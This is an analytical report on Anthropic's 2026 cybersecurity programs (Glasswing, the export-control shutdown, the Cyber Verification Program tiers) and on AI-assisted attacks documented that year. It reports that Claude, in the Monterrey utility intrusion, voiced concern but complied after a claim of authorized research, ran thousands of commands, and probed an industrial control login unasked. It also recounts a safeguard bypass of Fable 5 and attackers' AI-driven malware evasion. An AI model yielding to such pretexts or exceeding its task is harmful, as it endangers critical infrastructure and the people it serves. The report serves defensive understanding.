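Outsiders cannot check most of the 10,000 flaws. Anthropic had good reason to hold back the details of unpatched flaws, but readers must therefore rely on the partners' own counts and severity ratings. Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *Glasswing* that only the program's open-source findings can be measured from outside. When a partner such as Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly patches it, the flaw does not appear on any public list.

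By October, Anthropic was reporting a much larger total of at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities of all severities from the partners between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Of these and several thousand more from Anthropic's own open-source scans, more than 33,000 were rated high or critical. The figures came from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. That multiple is hard to assess because partners with a lot to report may have been more willing to answer, in which case the rest would add less than their number suggests.

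### Why repairs fell behind

In its May results, Anthropic wrote that progress in software security used to depend on how quickly people could find flaws, and now depended on how quickly they could verify, disclose and patch them. For example, suppose a company's security team used to find and fix twenty flaws a month. If the model now finds two hundred a month and the team still fixes twenty, more than a thousand will be waiting after six months.

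Companies can fix flaws in their own code more easily than open-source projects can, because they can assign paid staff and don't need a disclosure process to reach the people responsible. In the first three weeks after Anthropic opened Claude Security to all its Enterprise customers, users patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities with the publicly available Opus 4.7. Anthropic contrasted this with the much slower repair of open-source code. The comparison is rough, because the 2,100 includes flaws of any severity and Anthropic did not say how many flaws were found with the product in total.

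What the company reported about individual organizations in May is also uneven:

| Organization | Flaws found | Repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 2,000, of which 400 high or critical | no figure |
| Mozilla | 271 in Firefox 150 | all 271 |
| Palo Alto Networks | no figure | over five times as many patches as usual in its latest release |
| Microsoft | no figure | expected the number of new patches to keep growing for some time |
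| Oracle | several times faster than before | several times faster than before |

Only Mozilla's figures allow a comparison of flaws found with flaws fixed, and they show that a well-staffed company can keep up. Palo Alto Networks clearly fixed more flaws than it used to, but it is unclear how many remained. None of these organizations gave an average time for patching its own code, and the two-week average that Anthropic published in May is for open-source software. The evidence for a bottleneck inside companies therefore comes mostly from what partners told Anthropic and from the banks' scramble, rather than from measured backlogs.

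Anthropic took the larger releases as a sign that patched software was reaching users much more quickly. But users still have to install the patches. If the maker of the hypothetical water utility's forty controllers began to issue five times as many patches, the utility would have five times as many to test, and still only one planned shutdown in April to install them. Organizations that get access to Mythos also have to decide which flaws to fix first, and Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official who now works at the security company Halcyon, urged them in an interview to think about this before they start.

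Delay has also become more dangerous. IAPS cites figures from the website Zero Day Clock showing that the average time from a vulnerability's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. The figures cover about 3,500 pairs of vulnerabilities and exploits, so they leave out the many flaws that nobody is known to have exploited. If the website sorts flaws by year of disclosure, the figures also make exploitation in recent years look faster than it is, because a flaw disclosed in 2026 cannot yet have taken two years to be exploited. Even if the true average is considerably longer than 20 hours, it would still be much shorter than the wait for a utility's next shutdown.

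Anthropic advised developers to release patches sooner and network defenders to test and install them sooner. It also recommended measures that help even when a patch is late, such as safer default settings, two-factor authentication and thorough logs. It offered approved security teams the tools that it and its partners had built around Mythos. One tool maps a company's code, uses several copies of Claude to search it for flaws, sorts the findings and writes the reports. Another identifies the parts of the code an attacker would most likely target, so that the search can begin there.

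By June many partners were also using Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before release. Checking before release may matter more in the long run, because a flaw caught then never needs disclosure, a patch or a shutdown. Patches written by AI still need review. The Hacker News cited findings by the security companies 1Password and Veracode that such patches can introduce new weaknesses.

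### Industrial companies ask to be let in

None of the eleven launch partners mainly made industrial equipment. Soon after the launch, IAPS noted that the program seemed to leave out major manufacturers of operational technology (OT) components, such as Siemens, Rockwell Automation and Schneider Electric. It suggested a separate Glasswing for OT, which US national laboratories would run with AI developers and the manufacturers. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had already shown that such a partnership was practical through its work with Claude on a model water plant.

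In May the industry's complaints became public. Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* cited four anonymous people with knowledge of private discussions. They said OT companies and their industry groups had expressed frustration at recent meetings and were pressing for access. One did not think anyone was ignoring the industry's needs, but said the people who chose the first partners "weren't thinking in those terms". American Water, one of the largest US water utilities, had discussed Mythos with the White House's cyber office. Two sources said OT companies' applications were already under way.

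The companies had good reason to be annoyed. A US government advisory from April said that Iran-backed hackers had disrupted industrial control systems in several sectors, and that their targets included Rockwell equipment. Access to Mythos would have helped the companies find flaws, but that was already getting easier. IAPS cites a 2024 survey of 150 respondents by TXOne Networks, a company that sells OT security products. Only 15% of the organizations installed patches at least monthly. Asked what held them back, 48% named a lack of staff or expertise and 47% named worries about downtime. Mythos can help with expertise, but it can't make it safe to shut down equipment for patching.

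On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new group covered industries that the first had hardly included, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many of the new partners were vendors whose code lots of other organizations rely on. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, presumably because anyone who broke into a partner's account could obtain the model and a list of unpatched flaws.

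Anthropic also said in this announcement that it would "steadily shift" its support from finding vulnerabilities to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the patched software. It said it was talking to other organizations about reviewing and patching open-source flaws on a much larger scale.

Anthropic declined to name the new members, so only those that announced their own membership are known. Tolomia mentions the data management company Rubrik. On June 10, Hale (2026) reported in *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* that the telecommunications company BT was the first British firm to join publicly.

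Dragos, which specializes in OT security, announced that it had joined Project Glasswing and was using Mythos Preview to look for unknown vulnerabilities in its own products. Its main product monitors industrial networks, including those of power grids and water systems, for intruders, so a flaw in it would be serious. Fixing that flaw would not, however, fix flaws in industrial equipment such as pump controllers. Dragos also wanted to learn how well such models handle OT software, since most AI searches for vulnerabilities had been built for and tested on ordinary IT systems. It promised to share what it learned with other defenders.

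Sabin's list of the CIDP's founding partners in October includes Dragos, Rockwell Automation, the OT security company Nozomi Networks, and Hitachi, which makes equipment for power grids and railways. Anthropic did not name the members of the June group, so its announcements don't show whether Hitachi, Nozomi or Rockwell already had Mythos through Glasswing.

### The export controls of June 2026

On June 2 Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed the safeguards needed to release a model like Mythos, and that it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on them. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public and, on the same day, Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had gone from calling the technology too disruptive for any existing safeguards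 to selling a public version.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a US government order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone that day. The table shows who had access over the following weeks, based mostly on Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

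| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | general public | a small number of Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | nobody | nobody |
| June 26 | nobody | US organizations that the government had approved |
| July 1 | general public | the approved US organizations; Anthropic was still discussing other partners with the government |

Anthropic said the organizations approved on June 26 "operate and defend critical infrastructure", as quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic says Mythos 5 gets approval for small set of select customers*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the export controls on June 30, according to Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

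The order did not stop Glasswing altogether. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that all its other models would remain available. Taken literally, that included Mythos Preview for partners that still had it, but the company did not say whether any kept using it. Partners did lose the newer model for at least two weeks. Those outside the United States waited longer, although Anthropic had just recruited members in more than 15 countries. On August 21, Anthropic and the US government were still widening Glasswing members' access to Mythos, focusing on organizations that protect especially important infrastructure and meet strict security requirements.

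The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, itself a Glasswing partner, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the demonstration, including the small and much older Haiku 4.5. If these tests are right, attackers could already get the same help elsewhere, and the order took a tool away from defenders without limiting what attackers could do. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and was a party to the dispute, and according to the company, the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

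Critics disagreed about who was to blame. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that some people saw the order as another attempt by the Trump administration to punish Anthropic for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. Dean Ball, a policy expert who had briefly served in that administration, couldn't tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security, but called it "cartoonish" either way. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a weapon in every press release. He had a point, since the company had argued in April that the model was too dangerous for the public, and officials were likely to remember that when they heard of a bypass. But Anthropic had made that argument about a model without safeguards,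 and the one in the Amazon report had them.

To get the models back, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the classifier would also block harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and debugging. It promised the government earlier access to test powerful new models before release, quick notice of serious bypasses, and its threat reports ahead of publication. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a common scale for how serious a bypass is. The scale measures how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first of these.

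### From restricted access to finished products

In August Anthropic found a way to let more defenders benefit from Mythos without giving them direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that direct access poses the greatest risk, because a malicious user can keep trying to steer the model toward an attack. Someone who can only receive a security alert or a suggested patch has far fewer opportunities to do so. Security companies would therefore build Mythos 5 into products that hospitals, utilities and banks already use, where it would run in the background on a fixed task.

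From August 21, Enterprise customers could use Claude Security to scan their own code with Mythos 5, but they received only the findings and could not ask Mythos to write an exploit. To work on a patch, they used whichever Claude models their organization already had. Anthropic also set up a fund of $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, with patching first among its three purposes.

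This arrangement suits small organizations, which could not have handled a Glasswing membership and may not employ anyone who knows what to ask such a model. They depend on their security supplier to choose the right tasks and pass on the savings, and they still have to install the patches themselves. Two months later, the CIDP also reached utilities through the companies that protect them.

In October, when existing Glasswing members were about to move to a new tier of the Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic acknowledged that the partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities but that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It did not say how it measures risk or what reduction would be sufficient. The partners' total of 129,000 verified flaws was not accompanied by a count of how many they had fixed or how many customers had installed the patches. Outsiders can check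 progress in open-source software, and in November the security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that Anthropic had marked only 217 of nearly 38,000 findings there as fixed.

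## December 2025 to September 2026: AI-assisted attacks and what Anthropic reported

In January 2026 an unknown attacker broke into the office network of a public water and drainage company in Monterrey, Mexico, and had Claude explore it. Claude found a control interface for industrial equipment, which nobody had asked it to look for, and tried to log in but failed. The company serves roughly five million people, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Adversary Map OT Path During Mexican Water Utility Breach* (2026).

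The utility was one victim of a larger campaign. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* reports that the same attacker compromised 11 Mexican government organizations between December 2025 and February 2026. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, discovered the campaign. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), Gambit's researchers were testing new ways of observing hackers online when they found publicly accessible evidence of the attack, including long conversations with Claude.

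Gambit published its first findings on February 25 while announcing that it had raised $61 million, so it had a reason to make the discovery sound dramatic. It said the attacker had stolen nearly 195 million taxpayer records, among other data. SC Media wrote that Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach.

The evidence about the utility is stronger, because Gambit asked Dragos, the OT security company, to help examine it. Dragos reviewed more than 350 files, mostly AI-written attack scripts. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks and concluded that utilities need more of it, but it also played down the danger in several places, which makes its account more believable.

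### How Claude found the control interface

According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker used Claude to plan the intrusion and to write and run the attack tools. The attacker then used OpenAI's GPT models to analyze the data that came back and turn it into structured reports in Spanish.

Security writer Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a news report that Claude warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied, and ran thousands of commands on government networks. The attacker pretended to be looking for bugs. SC Media reported that when Claude flagged requests to delete logs, the attacker got around its objections by claiming to do authorized security research. The extortionist and the Chinese state group in Anthropic's 2025 reports had used much the same cover story.

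Claude's main tool was a 17,000-line program with 49 modules, all based on publicly known techniques. When something failed, Claude changed the program and tried again. It also turned a basic program for controlling compromised computers into a professional one within two days. Dragos thinks Claude cut the time for this kind of development from days or weeks to hours.

At the utility, the attacker asked Claude for a broad survey of the office network. Claude found a server that passes data between the industrial equipment and the office systems and lets staff monitor and control the equipment through a web page. Claude recognized what the server was for, rated it a valuable target, and read the manufacturer's documentation. It then compiled a list of likely passwords, including factory defaults and others specific to the utility, and tried them automatically.

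None of them worked, and the attacker went back to stealing data elsewhere. According to SecurityWeek, Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had accessed any control systems or could see into the industrial network. The attacker reportedly did take office data from the utility. SOCRadar lists about 3,500 procurement records and 5,000 records of suppliers' bids.

Dragos' main worry is that more intruders may attack OT in the future. Far more of them understand office networks than industrial ones. This attacker had shown no meaningful knowledge of OT, but Claude supplied it within hours. An ordinary data thief may therefore learn from a model that the victim's pumps are close by and worth trying to attack.

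Claude recognized the control system but could not operate it, because it never got past a login page that asked for a single password. If the utility had kept a factory default password, Claude's list might well have included it. Dragos also stressed that current models offered no new OT-specific abilities, and that it had not seen AI attack industrial systems autonomously in real intrusions.

The campaign ran for weeks. Anthropic banned the accounts after investigating Gambit's claims, which suggests that its own monitoring had not stopped the attacker in time.

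### A year of banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined how attackers used Claude across 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the Threat Intelligence team had identified the accounts. The study included only accounts with enough detail to classify, a subset of those Anthropic investigated and banned in that period.

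They summarized what each account had done and matched the actions to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 different techniques. They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts:

| Part of the score | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | clear intent, technical skill, links to known attackers, attempts to avoid detection |
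| Vulnerability | 0–35 | how far the model could enable the harm, and access through tools that can automate actions |
| Impact | 0–30 | actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement |

Security analysts traditionally multiply such factors, because an attack fails if any one of them is missing. Guru and colleagues add them instead. Their example is a beginner who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces an exploit that spreads by itself. If this person gets 0 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 20 for impact, multiplying gives zero and nobody looks at the case, while adding gives 50. The score therefore measures how much attention a case deserves, not how likely an attack is to succeed.

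Most attackers used Claude to prepare attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used it to write malware, and 84.4% used it to get around defenses, for example by disguising malicious code. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which means moving between machines in a network the attacker has already entered. These 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

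That difference results partly from how the score is calculated. Guru and colleagues write that it gives the most weight to lateral movement and similar activities, so accounts used for them will tend to score higher. The finding is still useful to Anthropic for deciding which accounts to examine first.

The number of techniques an attacker used was a poor guide to their skill or the risk they posed. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The Chinese espionage campaign of September 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. According to Guru and colleagues, the campaign stood out because its operators had built software that let Claude work largely by itself. ATT&CK, MITRE's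 catalogue of attack techniques, has no entry for this, and Anthropic is discussing additions with MITRE.

### How much the risk rose

In the first half of the year, 33% of the accounts were rated medium risk or higher, compared with 56% in the second half. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers conduct more sophisticated operations more easily, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

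The rise should also be interpreted cautiously because most of the accounts above the threshold were probably only just above it. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which used Anthropic's data on 793 attackers, put fewer than 1% of them in the high or critical tiers. The attackers' methods also changed much less than their scores. Use of Claude to find accounts inside a victim's network rose 8.9%, and use for phishing fell 8.6%, but the most common techniques stayed nearly the same all year. Some of the rise may therefore come from other parts of the score, such as clearer evidence of intent, which better monitoring would also produce.

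The sample also includes only people whom Anthropic caught. It presumably underrepresents careful attackers and those whom Anthropic banned before they left much to classify. It is hard to say whether this makes attackers look more or less dangerous than they really are, because the most skilled may have escaped notice, but so may many amateurs who asked Claude a few questions and gave up.

Anthropic also sees only what happens on Claude. The Monterrey attacker used GPT for analysis, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could see the whole operation from its own records. An attacker who writes malware with Claude and then breaks in with another company's AI would be counted as using AI only for preparation. The 6.5% for lateral movement is the share of accounts seen using Claude for it, and the share of these attackers who used any AI for it could be higher.

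### The September 2026 threat report

Anthropic published its next threat report on September 10, describing cases it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report is much broader than the study of banned accounts, and also covers propaganda, surveillance, fraud, weapons and biological misuse. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude misuse report*, noted cases with ties to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. The table covers the cyber operations. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, so they are not typical of misuse.

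| Attackers | Targets and results | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe; took email and drone technology | a Southeast Asian government body concerned with shipping |
| Criminals, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters group | companies in many industries; stole data and demanded payment | an energy company and an airline |
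| Chinese-speaking espionage group | about 50 organizations; took student data and citizens' records | energy companies among the targets |
| Russian-speaking criminal | hotel booking and finance platforms, then about 30 AI companies in four days | none reported |
| French-speaking activist, working alone | 42 political parties, media outlets and related organizations; got into at least 14 | none reported |
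| Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking fraudsters | people looking for cheap access to Claude; stole their login details | none reported |

These case studies do not include the Monterrey intrusion, although it falls within the period. So the best-documented attempt to use Claude to reach a utility's control systems is known from sources outside Anthropic.

The energy company case came closest of the September cases to involving physical equipment. The ShinyHunters affiliates claimed they could remotely control the charging current of electric-vehicle chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic reports this only as the criminals' claim, and they had reason to exaggerate because they were extorting their victims. Anthropic describes no attempt to interfere with a power plant or grid.

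### Measuring uplift

Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker causes with AI than without it. It looks at the speed, scale and depth of an operation but does not score them. It leaves depth largely undefined, though in practice the term seems to mean how far an attacker gets inside a victim's systems and how much they can do there.

The ShinyHunters case has enough detail to apply all three. The affiliates mostly got in with stolen passwords and access keys. They then took customer data and threatened to publish or sell it unless the victim paid.

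In one breach of a software company, the attackers went from first access to large-scale theft within hours. In another breach, they started with one stolen key and had full control of the victim's cloud systems about three hours later. Defenders who check their alerts the next morning would have been too late to stop either attack.

One French-speaking affiliate used ten rented cloud machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for access keys that programmers had left in the code. Another broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate, using AI agents for nearly all of the work, collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours.

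The best evidence for depth is that the criminals often didn't understand the systems they were in. They gave Claude a general goal, such as getting data out of a target, and Claude studied the system, wrote the necessary programs and kept going until it succeeded. Unusual configurations used to slow intruders down, and OT has long relied on this protection, but Anthropic thinks it has largely gone.

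These figures all describe attacks that used AI. Anthropic doesn't compare them with what the same people could have done without it, so any estimate of the size of the uplift is a guess. ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts, and criminals had long used automated programs to search for passwords. Without knowing how long a skilled team would have needed for the three-hour attack, nobody can say whether Claude made it twice as fast or twenty times as fast. There is good evidence of some uplift, because several of these criminals apparently depended on Claude to understand their targets.

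Attackers also benefited from stolen access keys to AI services. The affiliates took keys from several victims and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations. They did this at the victim's expense, and the activity appeared to come from the victim. The French-speaking activist ran an entire month-long campaign using stolen access. Banning accounts works poorly against such attackers because the account belongs to an innocent customer.

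### Which models the attackers used

The attackers in the cyber cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and credits their safeguards with greatly reducing the models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. The report's only case involving either family was illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers without permission.

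This is encouraging but weak evidence for the safeguards. Mythos was never public, and Fable 5 was available to the public for only about two of the months the report covers, so attackers had less time to try Fable and Anthropic had less time to catch them. At least one attacker was interested in newer models. The Russian-speaking criminal who attacked AI companies tried more than a dozen ways to get into a Claude model before its release, and all of them failed.

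### Exploits, or everything else in an attack

Much of the worry about AI and hacking is that models could find flaws and write exploits by the hundred, which attackers might use to overwhelm defenders. Anthropic agrees that this is a danger, but writes that "the risk from AI adoption is more pronounced across the cyber kill chain", meaning all the stages of an attack, from choosing a victim to selling the stolen data.

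Its argument is mainly economic. Attackers in the report used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched devices, and AI took over the labor of using them. Suppose breaking into the hypothetical water utility with the forty pumps would take $20,000 of skilled work, and the utility could pay at most $10,000 in ransom. The attack would lose money. If AI cuts the cost to $2,000, the utility becomes worth attacking, even though its systems are no weaker and the attacker has no new exploit.

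The Russian espionage group shows how AI can help attackers after a break-in. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if one did, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. Discovery used to slow attackers down and cost them money, because they had to build new tools. Anthropic says that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", change their tools faster than defenders can learn to recognize them.

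Verizon's figures point the same way. Less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions in Anthropic's data involved uncommon techniques, according to TechTarget.

However, the same threat report describes serious exploit production by the Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates at a university in Hunan. The group had Claude search for flaws in security products around the clock, write exploits for those flaws, and test the exploits on copies of the products in a lab. This search found several previously unknown flaws in one major security product. A separate search of network equipment found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. The group also tried to use exploits for such equipment against government organizations in several countries. Anthropic doesn't say how many of those attempts succeeded.

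The French-speaking activist also found a new flaw in the website software WordPress and used it to take over at least four sites. Anthropic still concludes that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. That is defensible if "technique" means a general type of attack, but website owners can't patch a flaw that nobody has reported, even if it is of a familiar type.

Anthropic's view fits the attacks it has seen, most of which would have worked without any new exploit, but it may fit attacks over the next few years less well. None of the attackers had Mythos, which is much better at exploiting flaws than Opus 4.6. Once criminals can use similar models without safeguards, exploits could become a much larger part of the problem.

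The report also warns against treating autonomy as a measure of danger. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step.

### Attacks on utilities seen from outside Anthropic

Stronger evidence of AI-assisted attacks on industrial controllers came from the US government on August 19, 2026, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies warned that hackers were targeting Siemens S7 controllers in the United States. *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors* (Kovacs, 2026) lists the US cybersecurity agency CISA among the agencies that issued the warning. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reported that energy, water and agricultural companies all use such controllers. The hackers searched the internet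 for controllers that anyone could reach, and used AI-generated scripts that looked like legitimate monitoring tools.

This went further than Monterrey, where Claude had stopped at a login page between the office network and the equipment, because these scripts were meant for the controllers themselves. The agencies called the campaign an "evolution" in capabilities and an "active threat", but the activity they described was reconnaissance and preparation. They warned that exploitation could disrupt industrial processes or damage equipment. The hackers were exploiting known vulnerabilities, which often have fixes or workarounds.

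The warning came during a wave of attacks on US water systems. Jones (2026) reported in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* that investigators suspected groups linked to Iran, and that support was growing for stricter oversight of utilities and more funding for them. Sabin (2026) argued in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* that AI was adding to weaknesses in utilities that experts had warned about for years. AI may not have caused the rise in attacks, even though it came during a year of rapid AI progress, because Iran-linked groups had political reasons to attack and had hit industrial systems before.

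Researchers have tested more directly what models can do. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) described research in which Claude helped develop attack strategies against controllers that water utilities and other industries use. In October, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported on newer research that pointed to further improvement, and warned that operators were running out of time. Like the simulations of the UK's AI Security Institute, these tests show what a model can do when someone sets it the task, but not how often attackers try it or whether a particular utility would notice.

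In one respect, the August warning is less discouraging for the hypothetical water utility than a zero-day would be, because the utility can respond without a patch from the manufacturer. The hackers were looking for controllers on the public internet, and the utility can usually take its forty controllers off the internet long before its planned shutdown in April.

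## October 6, 2026: who may use Claude for security work

Two days before the Cyber Mission began, Anthropic opened its Mythos models to many more defenders. It did this by merging Project Glasswing with the Cyber Verification Program (CVP), which had covered only Opus and Sonnet, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The merged program keeps the name CVP and covers all three model families.

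### How the safeguards get in defenders' way

Anyone can use the ordinary Claude models to review code, patch known flaws and triage security alerts. The models' safeguards may block more specialized tasks, such as checking whether an exploit works, according to *Cyber Verification Program*, the Anthropic help page that sets out the current rules.

In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, the German blogger van de Meer (2026) describes how Opus 5.5 stopped mid-answer while he was working in September, and the weaker Opus 4.8 took over. He points out that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results. A harmless question can therefore trigger them because of a file in the folder. According to the notice he received, the safeguards sometimes flag work unrelated to security. He applied to the Cyber Verification Program the same day and got access.

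### What each tier allows

All three tiers of the new CVP include the same models, currently Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The tiers differ in which requests the safeguards let through.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main tasks | responding to break-ins, analyzing malware, checking vulnerabilities | authorized trial break-ins, writing exploits | authorized attacks on critical systems, research into the most severe techniques |
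| Who can apply | organizations and individuals | organizations | organizations |
| Maximum number of users | no default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | two days | two weeks, currently longer because of demand | none |

Defense Access is for security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers and independent researchers. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Every applicant describes their security work. Individuals on the Pro plan can qualify, but they pay extra for Mythos. Six months earlier, Anthropic had considered the first Mythos model too dangerous to release to anyone but about 50 partners.

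Red Team Access is for penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission. They must prove that they do this professionally. A testing firm can show an accreditation, for example, or a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue for finding a vulnerability. In-house and government teams must confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance.

Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Applicants have to show that they are authorized to test such systems and explain which tasks they can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify.

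Project Glasswing's members went into the Specialized tier, the top tier. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* said they did not need new approval for the current models. The tier therefore began with organizations that Anthropic had chosen before it wrote its entry rules.

### Remaining limits and monitoring

In every tier, Anthropic bans extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data or devices, and any request with a stated malicious purpose. It also bans denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unavailable, and damage in the physical world. These last two bans could be awkward for people who test industrial equipment. For example, confirming the hypothetical pump flaw meant stopping a pump. Anthropic presumably doesn't object to stopping a spare pump on a workbench, but its list of bans has no exception for such tests.

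Anthropic normally keeps CVP members' data to look for misuse, and its staff can review activity that automated systems flag. Organizations already exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos can use the program without Anthropic keeping their data. This protects confidential code but presumably leaves Anthropic with less to examine if something goes wrong. The company can narrow or withdraw anyone's access at any time.

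Organizations must also protect their own accounts. Defense Access requires a second login step besides the password and access keys that expire within seven days. From December 15, 2026, the login must also resist phishing, and long-lived keys will no longer work. The two higher tiers add background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on which outside systems users' computers can connect to. Applicants attest that they meet these requirements, although Anthropic's software enforces some of them, such as the rules on keys.

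If the stolen key had expired after seven days, the ShinyHunters affiliates could not have used it for three weeks, though some of their break-ins took only hours.

### A small contractor applies

Suppose a contractor with five employees handles security for the water utility with the forty pumps. The contractor applies for Defense Access as a business and is approved two days later. It can now use Mythos to investigate a suspicious file on one of its own computers.

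The contractor may not yet do the same for the utility. By default, the CVP covers only an organization's own code, products and infrastructure, so the contractor needs a second approval, which takes about another week, to work on a customer's systems. Under this arrangement, which Anthropic calls a managed service, the contractor's staff run the model, review the results and give the utility a finished report. The utility never types a request or sees the model's raw output. Anthropic can remove the contractor from the program if it skips the second approval.

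With both approvals, the contractor can check whether a reported flaw in the pump controllers is real. Then the utility asks for a trial break-in on its network, which requires Red Team Access. The contractor has no accreditation and has never been credited for a CVE entry. Anthropic has another route for small firms, but it requires a business registration at least a year old, public information about the firm's testing services, evidence of recent work, and at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. The contractor doesn't qualify because only one of its five employees has such a certificate.

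The contractor keeps its Defense Access and can reapply after seven days, but a second employee would probably need months to earn the certificate. In the meantime, the utility could hire a larger testing firm, which would need its own approval to serve customers. This requirement makes sense because a mistake during a trial break-in could interrupt the water supply, but it also favors firms that small utilities may not be able to afford.

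The contractor probably can't get Specialized Access and probably doesn't need it. The boundary is unclear, however, because Anthropic lists authorized penetration testing under Red Team Access but penetration testing of critical infrastructure under Specialized Access, and a water plant is critical infrastructure. Anthropic reserves Specialized Access, the top tier, for "systemically important" infrastructure, which a small utility presumably isn't.

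The utility could also apply for Defense Access itself. Work on its own pumps would then count as internal, and the utility would need only one approval. But it would need someone who can use Mythos well, and it may have hired the contractor because it has nobody like that. The CIDP, launched two days later, gives models and on-site engineers to companies that protect such utilities, so the utility may benefit without applying for anything.

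### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's safeguards cause the same problem, and the company has a similar solution. Its Trusted Access for Cyber program checks who users are and then blocks less of their security work. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrated this in May with a published vulnerability. The standard GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for it. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote one for a demonstration server but refused to attack a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only selected defenders could use, prepared the live attack and tested it on a local copy.

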